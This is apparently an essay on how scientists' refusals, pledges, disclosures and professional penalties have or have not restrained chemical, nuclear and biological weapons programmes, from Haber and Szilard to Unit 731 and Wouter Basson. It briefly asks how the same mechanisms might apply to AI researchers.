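# Scientists' refusal and professional ethics as a restraint on weapons development, and what they could do for AI

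## What would it mean for scientists to enforce a weapons taboo?

Weapons programmes need scientists and engineers, and over the past century some scientists have refused the work. Others have signed pledges against it, written codes of conduct for their professions or reported what colleagues were doing. The hope is that a profession can hold back a weapon even when no government or international body checks who is building it. Biological weapons are the obvious test of that hope, since nearly every country has promised not to make them and no inspectors check whether countries keep the promise.

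Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the treaty had 190 member states by the end of 2025. In *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, the Harvard biologist Meselson (2001) noted that the treaty came without inspections, penalties, a budget or any organisation to run it. Its members have since set up a small support unit, which handles administration but does not carry out inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can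 ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the investigation.

Chemical weapons have a stricter treaty, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Under it, governments declare their weapons and weapons plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit to confirm the declarations and watch the destruction. Inspectors also visit civilian factories that make more than set amounts of certain chemicals, and they can visit a suspect site at short notice even if its government hasn't declared it. In 2025 they carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Chemistry World has reported that the OPCW confirmed all declared stockpiles are gone.

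Inspectors can miss weapons that a state doesn't declare. Syria hid part of its chemical weapons programme from the OPCW for years. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), inspectors verified in August 2026 the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Bashar al-Assad's government had never declared. But the BWC has no inspectorate to look for violations at all.

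Governments have long tried to change that. Negotiations on a binding verification instrument began in 1995, according to Perry Robinson's *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998). SIPRI records that the latest round of talks ended 2025 in procedural deadlock. Verification was still an open subject when a working group met in August 2026, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. The article lists "scientific responsibility" among the things the convention's effectiveness has always depended on.

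To the extent that the ban on biological weapons has held, something other than inspection has sustained it. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but carried on with a large weapons programme. Even so, the only use of modern biological weapons that Meselson could point to was by the Japanese army in Manchuria, and no government today admits to having or wanting them.

Self-interest explains some of this. According to Meselson, the United States gave up its programme in 1969 partly because it was pioneering a technology that many other states could copy, and gained nothing that justified the risk. National criminal laws and fear of retaliation may help too. But a biological weapons programme needs people who know how to grow, process and disperse pathogens, and a ban without inspectors depends partly on whether they are willing to do that work.

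### Taboos, bans and refusals

Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) studies how the use of nuclear weapons came to seem unthinkable. It treats a norm as a standard of right and wrong, and a taboo as an especially forceful norm that marks some behaviour as dangerous. People expect something terrible, or at least unpredictable, to happen if anyone breaks a taboo. For weapons, both words refer to a shared rule that some act is unacceptable. Shame, habit and fear of exposure uphold that rule alongside the law.

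Tannenwald defines the taboo as the belief about the behaviour, and treats the behaviour only as evidence for it. Many years without an attack therefore do not prove that a taboo exists. Better evidence includes the way people talk about the weapon, the agreements they sign and the plans their armies drop. She also describes the nuclear taboo as a "bright line" norm, because crossing the threshold from non-use to use would at once put people in a new world, with consequences they cannot imagine.

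The taboo she describes covers only the first use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers may build bombs and prepare to use them, so a physicist who designs warheads for one of them does not break the taboo. In biology, developing weapons is itself forbidden, so a microbiologist can break the rule in the laboratory, years before a weapon is ready to use. If scientists can enforce a taboo at all, it is likely to be one like this, which forbids something scientists themselves do.

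The belief was also older than the treaty. The BWC's preamble calls the use of biological weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, reports that its negotiators meant to write down an existing taboo. James Leonard, an American diplomat, spoke of getting it "on the books".

A norm-only ban is a prohibition with no inspectors and no other routine way to check compliance. Perry Robinson uses a similar idea when he calls a regime "underdeveloped" if it has a norm and rules but no procedures for carrying them out. The BWC is almost a norm-only ban. Its members exchange some information voluntarily and can complain to the Security Council, but neither is verification, which is organised checking, by inspection, declaration or measurement, that a party is keeping a rule.

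Verification would be hard in biology in any case, because the BWC bans activities according to their purpose and contains no list of forbidden germs or machines. A laboratory may keep anthrax if the type and quantity make sense for vaccines or other peaceful work. The treaty works this way because much of the equipment is dual use, meaning it can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Meselson describes a plant near Terre Haute, Indiana, that the United States built in 1944 to fill anthrax bombs. Its twelve fermenters held 20,000 gallons each. A few years after the war, the government leased the plant to a company that made antibiotics.

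An inspector looking at a fermenter may not be able to tell whether it is for weapons or peaceful use. The people who run it usually have a better idea, although a secretive employer can hide its purpose from many of them. Scientists are often the only people outside the chain of command who know what the work is for. This is the main reason to think they matter more under a ban that relies only on a norm than under one that is verified.

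Refusal means declining, leaving or boycotting work on moral grounds, alone or with others. It covers both a chemist who quietly turns down a job offer and a department that votes to take no military money. A pledge is narrower. It is a signed public promise not to do a named kind of work, and people can sign one without ever having been offered that work.

### Four ways to restrain a programme

Scientists can enforce a weapons taboo most directly by withholding their labour. Biological weapons programmes have needed a lot of it. By the end of the Second World War, Fort Detrick, the centre of American research on germ weapons, had about 250 buildings and employed some 3,400 people. Meselson cites this scale against the common view that such weapons are easy to make. A boycott could in principle disrupt a programme of that size, but in practice its effect depends largely on replaceability,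 the degree to which others would do the work of those who refused. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, in late 1944. The project went on without him, and the United States tested a bomb the following July.

Refusers also have to overcome what Perry Robinson calls the "double loyalty" of scientists, to their country and to their science. After 1945, some scientists put one loyalty first and risked the contempt of colleagues who had chosen the other. Most, by his account, avoided the choice by deciding that weapons were a political matter with no place in the laboratory. This avoidance is a serious obstacle to any boycott, because a boycott needs large numbers of scientists to take part.

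Scientists can also stigmatise the work, so that fewer people want to do it and governments find it harder to defend. Perry Robinson writes that one aim of the Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists concerned with disarmament, was to strengthen the long-standing "vilification" of chemical and biological warfare. Stigma has an advantage over a boycott because it reaches people recruiters have not yet approached. It can also grow when powerful states oppose it. Tannenwald found that the American government resisted a taboo on nuclear use for years, but that a grassroots anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons did much to create one. Her evidence supports the view that people outside government can build a taboo. It is weaker evidence about scientists in particular, who were one group among many, and the process took decades.

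The third possibility is exposure, in which someone inside or near a programme tells the outside world about it. Arms-control specialists call this societal verification when citizens do it routinely. In August 2025, for example, chemical weapons experts who had served Syria's Assad government before it fell told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait until January 2026 for safe conditions, and when they arrived the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

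The Syrian experts spoke only after the government they had worked for had fallen, so their information helped with the cleanup but did not restrain the programme while it ran. They could take that information to the OPCW, which could plan a visit, sample the storage tanks it found at the base and report to every member state. A microbiologist with the same kind of knowledge has no inspectorate to call, and would have to find a journalist, a foreign government or a state willing to take the matter to the Security Council. Meselson argued that declarations and inspections deter cheating because they threaten to expose it. Under a norm-only ban, that threat has to come from intelligence agencies or insiders, and insiders run the greater personal risk.

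Finally, a profession can punish members who do the forbidden work. Universities can decline to hire them, journals can reject their papers, and licensing bodies can revoke their licences. In 2013 South Africa's medical regulator found Wouter Basson, a cardiologist who had led the apartheid government's chemical and biological weapons programme, guilty of unprofessional conduct. The programme had closed about twenty years earlier, and punishment this late can only warn others. Professional penalties matter most to people who want a career in open science or who need a licence, as doctors do but most research scientists do not. Most of these penalties have little effect on weapons scientists whose government pays them well and forbids them to publish.

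### A clear conscience, a delay and a stop

A scientist can refuse to work on a weapon and have a clear conscience without affecting the programme. When Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, he stopped helping to build a weapon he had come to think unnecessary. His departure mattered to him, and later to others as an example, but there is no sign that it delayed the bomb.

Slowing a programme is a different result, and it can be very valuable. The anthrax plant at Terre Haute was ready to start weapons production in the summer of 1945, with capacity to fill half a million bombs a month and a large British order already placed. The war ended before it made any. Meselson records no refusal that caused this, but the case shows how much can depend on a few months. Delay is also the most that refusers can usually hope for, since a determined government can train new people or offer more money. Its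 value depends on what else happens in the time gained, such as the end of a war or a change of government.

Stopping a programme means ending the work and removing the capacity to resume it. The American renunciation of offensive biological weapons in 1969 meets that standard, because the government destroyed its stocks and dismantled the facilities or converted them to peaceful use. A president made that decision, whatever part scientists had in it, and it did not stop anyone else. Officials of the former Soviet programme later said that Moscow had believed the renunciation was a hoax to cover a secret effort, and the Soviet Union intensified its own preparations. When outsiders cannot check that scientists have stopped, their counterparts abroad may not believe it, even if it is true, and may work faster.

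The cases of refusal, pledging and exposure that follow therefore count as restraint only where a programme slowed or stopped. A single well-placed informant can meet that standard when a petition with thousands of names may not.

### Why the question has reached AI

No treaty with inspectors covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A few companies build these systems, and a limited number of people do the leading research. If governments don't check what the companies do, these researchers are among the few people who could hold back dangerous work that makes AI more capable rather than safer. Some AI employees issued a public statement in July 2026, and it is possible to estimate roughly how many would have to refuse before a project slowed.

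The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks, though. The BWC codified an old and widespread revulsion against using disease as a weapon. AI capability research is legal and well paid, and the same result may go into a medical tool and a dangerous one. AI researchers who wanted to enforce a taboo would first have to establish one and agree on exactly what it forbids.

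## Who refused weapons work in the two world wars?

Chemists broke an existing rule when they made the first modern poison gas weapons. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 banned poison weapons and shells meant to spread asphyxiating gas, and the main European powers had ratified them. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of steel cylinders and let the wind carry at least 150 tons of chlorine into the Allied trenches. Fritz Haber, a chemist who directed a research institute in Berlin, devised the plan and went to the front to supervise it.

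Haber then turned his institute over to work on poison gas. According to Schummer's *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (2018), its staff grew from fewer than 20 in 1914 to almost 2,000 in 1918, and about 1,000 German scientists eventually worked on chemical warfare, most of them in industry. Haber held that the legality of gas was for the high command to judge and that a scientist's duty in wartime was to his country. He also argued that gas would save lives by shortening the war.

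That argument helped persuade Otto Hahn, a radiochemist who later co-discovered nuclear fission. In his memoirs, Hahn recalled objecting that gas would violate the Hague rules. Haber replied that the French had used it first and that an earlier peace would spare countless soldiers, and Hahn joined him. Historians have found no noticeable resistance among the institute's staff. Many senior army officers disliked gas more than the chemists did, at least at first.

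By his own later account, the physicist Max Born turned down an invitation to join Haber's work on poison gas. He objected to gas but accepted other military research, and spent much of the war in an army office in Berlin, working out how to locate enemy guns by their sound. His refusal kept one theoretical physicist out of the gas programme, which made no visible difference to it.

Emil Fischer, the leading German chemist of the day, sat on the army's chemical warfare committee and advised Haber's institute. In one of the better-known stories of dissent, repeated by the San Diego Jewish World, he told Haber that he wished him failure "from the bottom of my patriotic heart". If he did say it, he went on helping anyway.

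The other story concerns Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, also a chemist, who shot herself on the night after a party for the success at Ypres. Haber left for the eastern front the same day. Many accounts treat her death as a protest, but Friedrich and Hoffmann (2017), in *Clara Immerwahr*, found little evidence for this. They traced the claim that she called gas warfare a "perversion of science" to a 1967 biography of Haber that gives no source. In letters written within days of her death, two acquaintances blamed an unhappy marriage. But the physicist James Franck, who had served in Haber's gas unit, told an interviewer in the 1950s that Haber's gas work had surely played a part. Her motives remain uncertain.

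### Hermann Staudinger's objection

Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist, criticised the First World War from Zurich, where he was a professor and the German army could not easily reach him. He also challenged Haber directly over gas, according to the Science History Institute's *Hermann Staudinger*. He based part of his case on a comparison of the two sides' usable energy, which he calculated from each country's coal output. The sides were roughly equal at the start of the war, but American entry tipped the balance, because the United States already had more than twice Germany's energy from coal by 1912. He published calculations of this kind in 1917 and 1918.

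Staudinger's *La technique moderne et la guerre*, published in the Red Cross's journal in May 1919, opened with the organisation's warning that science had spread the suffering of war to whole populations. The French translation called gas warfare "criminal". A few years later, in his *Rapport technique sur la guerre chimique* for the Red Cross, Staudinger complained that his German word had been *unheilvoll*, which is closer to "disastrous", and said he had no intention of taking a moral position on gas. He now thought that gas was no more inhumane than older weapons and that a special ban on it was no longer justifiable. But he wanted to protect civilians behind the front from poison and every other kind of attack.

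Staudinger may have sincerely changed his mind, since his report cited new casualty statistics that had altered expert opinion. But the Science History Institute also records that he largely renounced his opposition while securing a professorship at Freiburg, which he took up in 1926, and that his earlier stand continued to cause him problems in his career. Pressure from his profession appears to have influenced him more than he influenced the profession, and nothing suggests that his criticism slowed German gas work.

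### American chemists fight the ban

Staudinger noted in his report that specialists, especially in English-speaking countries, were campaigning to keep chemical weapons. The strongest campaign was in the United States. In June 1925 American diplomats signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but still let countries make them. Within two months more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society, meeting in Los Angeles, passed resolutions against it. The Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925) reported that they called the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety.

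The chemists argued that gas was effective, that countries would use any effective weapon whatever treaties they had signed, and that a ban would hamper defence research. They also claimed that gas was humane. According to British army figures, only about 3 per cent of gas casualties died, a far lower share than for other weapons. Historians now dispute these figures, and doctors at the time knew little about the lasting damage from gas. The comparison also depended on gas replacing shells and bullets, but armies in the First World War had used all of them together.

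Self-interest and comradeship mattered too. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the army's wartime Chemical Warfare Service, which was struggling to stay in existence in peacetime. The society lobbied every senator, and a meeting with the secretary of state in November 1926 produced no compromise. When the Senate debated the protocol that December, hardly anyone defended it, and the State Department withdrew it without a vote.

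It is hard to separate the chemists' influence on this outcome from other causes. In 1922 the Senate had approved a treaty with a similar ban by 72 votes to none, seven weeks after the signing. This time the government waited nearly eighteen months, which gave opponents time to organise, and failed to enlist the army and navy leaders who might have supported the treaty. Veterans' groups also petitioned against it. But the society gave the opposition scientific authority, and senators heard little expert advice on the other side.

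The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975, five years after the society reversed its position, but it did not use lethal gas in the Second World War. The chemists helped delay a legal commitment by half a century, but their campaign did not lead to the gas warfare they had defended. It also shows that a profession may not support a taboo against a weapon, particularly when many of its members have worked on it.

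### Szilard asks physicists to stop publishing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, wanted physicists to withhold their results from a dangerous government. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. If each split released spare neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. In February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was working on the same question, to suggest that physicists might have to keep such results to themselves.

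Joliot's team published in March, reporting that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's allies then cabled Paris with a more definite proposal for secrecy, which Joliot declined. He had some reason to doubt that secrecy would work, because American newspapers had already reported related findings and not every laboratory had agreed to keep quiet. His group also believed in open science and wanted credit for being first. On 22 April it published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. The physicists in New York also published the results that Szilard had persuaded them to hold back.

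Two days after that April paper, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive. Other German physicists approached the education ministry the same month. Germany's physicists were good and would probably have reached the question without Joliot's help, but publication seems to have sped them up. One prominent laboratory defeated the scheme by publishing, because the other groups then had no reason to hold back.

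A similar scheme succeeded a year later. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, then persuaded journal editors to send sensitive papers to a committee that could ask authors to hold them back. The scheme was voluntary, but the war had made the danger plainer, there were few journals to persuade, and authors could keep their claim to priority because editors recorded the date each paper arrived. The physicist Louis Turner's 1940 paper on what would become the plutonium route to a bomb was not published until 1946.

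Szilard's supporters have also credited this secrecy with keeping Germany from building a working reactor. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Enrico Fermi's measurements in New York showed that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard pressed him not to publish them. In 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite that was less pure than he believed and concluded that it was unsuitable. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which came from a single vulnerable plant in Norway. On this account, Bothe's error went uncorrected because Fermi did not publish his results.

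The historian Mark Walker disputes this. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities were the problem, and army officials knew that purer graphite might work. They judged it too expensive given that Norwegian heavy water was available. Fermi's paper might still have changed their minds, though they had already heard most of what they would have learned from it.

Secrecy also drew attention to the American work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission by the leading researchers, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. In any case, Szilard had never aimed to prevent every bomb. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the danger, and he later worked on the American project.

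### Refusing the bomb, and leaving it

Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission after fleeing Berlin for Sweden, turned down an invitation in 1943 to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. She reportedly said she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Franco Rasetti, an old colleague of Fermi's then teaching in Quebec, declined to join the British-Canadian project in Montreal and later turned mostly to studying fossils and plants. Both were excellent physicists, but the projects had many others, and neither refusal caused any known delay. Because the work was secret, their refusals couldn't influence other scientists who were deciding whether to join.

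Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had the same weakness. He had joined because he feared a German bomb and thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in 1944, Rotblat learned from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, that Germany had given up its bomb effort, and he asked to leave.

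According to Rotblat, American security officers then produced a file that accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false, but he had to promise not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Rotblat reported the remark at dinner from memory four decades later, though Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start. Rotblat later helped to found Pugwash, but his colleagues could not follow his example in 1944 because he kept his reasons secret.

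Many scientists at Los Alamos did not know in 1944 that Germany had no bomb, because the intelligence was secret. This does not explain why they kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when everyone knew and the work sped up. Rotblat thought that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others wanted to end the war with Japan or feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use it.

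Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, remembered organising a meeting there on what the bomb would mean for civilisation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him that the world needed to know about the weapon before it designed the United Nations. Decades later Wilson said that he wished he had stopped to reconsider when Germany fell, but that leaving had not occurred to him or, as far as he knew, to his friends. The project had begun as insurance against Hitler, but it had since taken on other purposes, the scientists had become close friends, and nobody had agreed in advance when to stop.

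Scientists in Chicago had more time to object because their part of the work was largely finished. In June 1945 James Franck, who had served in Haber's gas unit, chaired a committee that urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. In July Szilard collected 70 signatures for a petition to President Truman. Neither appeal changed the decision. These scientists challenged the use of the bomb after they had helped to build it, when the government no longer needed their labour.

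### Did German physicists hold back?

The largest claim for wartime refusal is that Werner Heisenberg and other German physicists quietly kept a bomb from Hitler, as the journalist Robert Jungk suggested in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956). If true, this would be the clearest case of scientists stopping a weapon from within. The journalist Thomas Powers argued more fully in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg steered officials away from a serious effort.

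The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where British intelligence held ten German scientists from July 1945 and recorded them through hidden microphones. Britain released the transcripts in 1992. On the evening of the Hiroshima bombing, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, suggested that they had failed to build a bomb because the physicists had, on principle, not wanted to succeed. Hahn replied that he did not believe that but was thankful they had failed. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

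Heisenberg's technical remarks also suggest that he had not solved the problem and hidden the answer. That evening he estimated that a bomb would need about a ton of the rare uranium isotope, many times the true amount. He probably would not have made that mistake among friends if he had known the answer. Powers points out that Heisenberg gave his colleagues a much better account about a week later, and takes this as a sign that he had known more than he admitted. It could equally show how fast he could work once he knew that a bomb was possible.

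Max von Laue, an opponent of the Nazis who was also at Farm Hall, wrote in 1959 that the others had developed their version of events in conversations there, and that he had heard no one raise an ethical point of view. Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, and Bohr remembered him giving the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Bohr recorded this in letters he drafted after reading Jungk's book but never sent, which his family's archive released in 2002. Jungk eventually disowned the physicists' version of events and said they had misled him.

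Walker gives a more ordinary explanation. In early 1942 the army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of most of the research. The physicists kept trying to build a reactor until the last weeks of the war. Some may have been relieved that no one ordered them to build a bomb, and Heisenberg may not have pushed as hard as he could have. But neither would amount to refusal, and the army's decision is enough to explain why the German project stayed small.

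### A germ-weapons scientist changes sides

The bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury became a critic of biological weapons only after he had helped start the American programme. In 1942 he and Elvin Kabat, both at Columbia University, wrote a report on which germs might make weapons. Vogel (2021), in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, describes how they built on the observation that some microbes that don't normally spread through the air often infected the people who studied them, through laboratory accidents. They reasoned that these microbes were promising candidates for a weapon. Scientists advising the American military read the report, and Rosebury went to work on airborne infection at Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick).

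After the war he returned to Columbia, and in 1947 he and Kabat published their wartime report in a scientific journal. The report gave citizens a rare chance to learn what germ warfare might involve, but any foreign government could also use it as a guide to the most promising agents. He also began to speak in public, lecturing in New York in January 1948 on "Bacterial Warfare and the Problem of Peace". In 1949 he published a book for general readers, *Peace or Pestilence*.

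Leaving made it harder for Rosebury to criticise the programme with authority. Vogel explains that scientists outside the secrecy system had to argue about research they could no longer see, while prominent microbiologists who advised the military helped to keep dissent in check within the profession. Rosebury's conscience had not stopped him from working on germ weapons during the war. He wrote in 1963 that he and his colleagues at Detrick had settled the ethical question as the equally good men who worked on the atomic bomb had. The germ-weapons programme continued for more than twenty years after he left. Vogel gives critics like him some credit for its end in 1969, but his wartime work had helped to start it.

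## What happened to the scientists who did the forbidden work?

Most of the scientists who worked on germ weapons and nerve gas in the Second World War, including some who had killed prisoners in experiments, went back to ordinary careers. A taboo is easier to ignore if people who break it face no consequences, so it matters how governments and professions treated these scientists.

The law at the time forbade less than it does now. The Geneva Protocol allowed countries to make chemical and germ weapons, so a chemist who invented a nerve agent in 1938 did not violate it, and Japan had not ratified it. But killing prisoners was a crime, and most of the prosecutions that followed were for crimes against prisoners.

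### The bargain over Unit 731

Ishii Shiro, an army doctor, built up Japan's germ-weapons programme in occupied Manchuria. At its main base near Harbin, the staff of Unit 731 deliberately infected prisoners and cut some open alive. Historians believe about 3,000 people died in the experiments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. paid Unit 731 members for data* (2005). The army also spread disease among Chinese civilians, and some estimates put the deaths from those attacks at about 200,000. As Soviet troops approached in August 1945, the staff killed the surviving prisoners, blew up buildings and fled.

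Murray Sanders, a microbiologist from Camp Detrick, began questioning Japanese germ-weapons scientists that autumn. His interpreter, Naito Ryoichi, had worked with Ishii. Naito described how the programme was organised but swore that nobody had experimented on prisoners. Decades later, Sanders recalled that General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, had let him promise Naito that there would be no prosecutions. If he remembered correctly, the Americans offered immunity before they knew what crimes it would cover. A second investigator, Arvo Thompson, questioned Ishii early in 1946 and also heard nothing about human experiments.

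In January 1947, Soviet prosecutors asked to question Ishii and two of his colleagues. They had captured officers from the unit who described the experiments. Washington agreed to supervised interviews, but ordered that the Japanese not tell the Soviets about their earlier talks with Americans. It also sent another Detrick scientist, Norbert Fell, to get the information first. Members of the unit now admitted to Fell that they had experimented on people, and a group of them wrote a 60-page report on the results. Ishii offered more detail in return for written immunity for himself, his superiors and his subordinates.

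In May MacArthur's headquarters asked Washington for permission to tell the Japanese that their information would stay in intelligence channels and would not be used as evidence of war crimes. The request went to a committee of the State, War and Navy departments, which circulated a report, dated 1 August 1947 according to China Daily (2022). The drafters argued that the data were worth more to American security than a prosecution, and that a public trial would give the data to every other country. They knew that the United States was then prosecuting German doctors for similar experiments.

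State Department officials thought a formal promise might seriously embarrass the country later and suggested getting the data without one. It is unclear whether Ishii ever received anything in writing. But the Americans did not charge him or any other member of the unit over the experiments.

The Americans also paid for the information. In 2005 the historian Tsuneishi Keiichi found two memoranda from July 1947 by Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief. Christopher Reed explains in *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* that the memoranda show the scientists received cash and other rewards as well as immunity. Edwin Hill, who led the last group of Detrick investigators in autumn 1947, put the total cost at 250,000 yen and called it a pittance compared with the cost of the original research. He added that American laboratories could not have obtained such data because of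 scruples about human experiments.

The judges at the Tokyo war crimes tribunal heard almost nothing of this. One of them, the Dutch lawyer Bert Röling, wrote in 1981 that it was bitter to learn so late what the American government had kept from the court.

### The trial at Khabarovsk

The Soviet Union held its own trial in Khabarovsk in the last week of December 1949. The twelve defendants included General Yamada Otozo, who had commanded Japan's army in Manchuria, several senior medical officers and a few junior staff. The court convicted them all of making or using biological weapons and sentenced them to between two and 25 years in labour camps. The Soviet Union had abolished the death penalty in 1947, so the 25 years Yamada and three others received was close to the most the court could impose, though some historians suspect that the defendants traded information for leniency. The surviving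 prisoners had all gone home by the end of 1956.

American officials in Tokyo dismissed the Khabarovsk trial as propaganda meant to distract attention from the many Japanese prisoners whom Moscow had not accounted for. Western readers had reason to be sceptical, since Soviet courts were known for staged trials and forced confessions. The Soviet government published much of the testimony in English in 1950, and historians later confirmed its main claims, partly from American files. But few people outside the communist countries believed the charges at the time, so the verdicts had little chance of warning scientists elsewhere.

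Ishii died at home in 1959. Naito founded a commercial blood bank that grew into Green Cross, a large pharmaceutical company, and hired Kitano Masaji, who had commanded Unit 731 for part of the war. Yoshimura Hisato, who had led the unit's frostbite experiments, became president of a medical university in Kyoto and received the Order of the Rising Sun, a state honour. Others from the unit took posts in university medical schools and at Japan's National Institute of Health. Their former colleagues knew what they had done and could see that it had not damaged their careers.

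### German scientists after the war

The best-known punishments came from the Nuremberg doctors' trial, in which an American court tried 23 people, most of them physicians, for crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. On 20 August 1947 the judges convicted 16 of them, and seven were later hanged. Some of the experiments were related to chemical warfare because they tested treatments for mustard gas burns. But the judges punished the defendants for what they had done to prisoners, and did not rule that doctors must stay out of weapons research.

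The judges at Nuremberg acquitted seven defendants, including Kurt Blome, who had led German research on biological weapons. They thought he might well have been preparing to test such weapons on people, but found no proof that he had done so. Within about three months, scientists from Detrick were interviewing him about his work. In 1951 the US Army's Chemical Corps gave him a contract to work in the United States because of his weapons research. American consular officials refused him a visa because of his Nazi record, so the army employed him as a doctor at one of its bases near Frankfurt instead.

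Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, helped to develop the nerve agent sarin and oversaw a nerve-gas factory at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland. He also oversaw a synthetic rubber plant at Auschwitz. In 1948 an American court at Nuremberg sentenced him to eight years in prison for his part in using slave labour at Auschwitz, but did not convict him for making nerve gas. John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, released him early, in 1951. Ambros went on to advise chemical companies, including the American firm W. R. Grace, and joined the board of Chemie Grünenthal, which developed the drug thalidomide.

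Both sides in the Cold War wanted the expertise of other nerve-gas specialists. The Soviet army captured the Dyhernfurth factory and moved equipment and some German specialists east to help start Soviet production. British and American officers questioned Gerhard Schrader, the chemist who had discovered the first nerve agents while looking for insecticides. He later returned to insecticide research at Bayer. The US Army brought another German chemist, Friedrich Hoffmann, to its chemical weapons centre at Edgewood, Maryland, where he worked on nerve agents.

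Hoffmann came to the United States under Operation Paperclip, which recruited about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists. Most worked on rockets, aircraft and other technology that no taboo covered. President Truman's 1946 policy excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi or had actively supported Nazism. In 1985 the journalist Linda Hunt showed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the officials running the programme had sent back for revision some army investigators' reports that would have disqualified candidates. One report in 1947 called the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun a potential security threat, but a revised version a few months later said he might not be one.

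### What were officials trying to hide?

Governments may have wanted the knowledge and so taught scientists that weapons work carries no penalty. The dates support this view. The judges in the doctors' trial gave their verdict less than three weeks after a committee in Washington had argued in its report for shielding the Japanese. One important difference between the two groups was that Ishii's had unique data, which the Soviet Union was also trying to get. A scientist who knew about both cases could reasonably have concluded that useful results offered better protection than good conduct.

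The secrecy of these deals suggests that officials also felt some pressure from the taboo. The State Department worried about embarrassment, and the Paperclip staff would not have needed to change files they thought the public would accept. By Tannenwald's standard, such behaviour is evidence that a norm existed even while people were breaking it.

The secrecy is good evidence of a taboo on deadly experiments with prisoners, but much weaker evidence of one on weapons research. American officials concealed how the Japanese had obtained their data and their own protection of the people responsible. They did not treat developing germ weapons as shameful in itself. The War Department announced in January 1946 that the United States had worked on biological weapons during the war, and Rosebury and Kabat published their report on possible agents the following year.

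Even the taboo on experiments could not deter much while the deals stayed secret, because the public did not know whom to condemn. The American journalist John W. Powell published the evidence of Ishii's deal in 1980 and 1981, more than twenty years after Ishii died.

Governments may also have defensible reasons for leniency. If the United States had prosecuted everyone with useful knowledge, some might have gone to work for the Soviet Union, and others would have had good reason to stay silent. Investigators often need testimony from the people who did the work. This argument is stronger for an amnesty given in return for public testimony than for what happened in Japan, where the United States gave leniency in return for information and kept that information for its own weapons programme.

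Scientists who made such weapons without government backing have fared much worse. In 2018 Japan hanged Tsuchiya Masami, the chief chemist of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, whose members killed commuters on the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The crime was mass murder, so the case doesn't prove that Japan punishes weapons research itself. But Ishii's staff had killed far more people, and no Japanese court tried them.

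### Wouter Basson and the medical council

Developing germ weapons was plainly illegal by the time South Africa's Project Coast began in the early 1980s, because the country had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 (James, Beng and Uhlig, 2026, *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable*). The programme's front companies produced tear gas and looked for poisons that would leave no trace in a body. The case of Wouter Basson, who headed the programme, is the best modern test of whether a court or a profession will punish a scientist for this kind of work.

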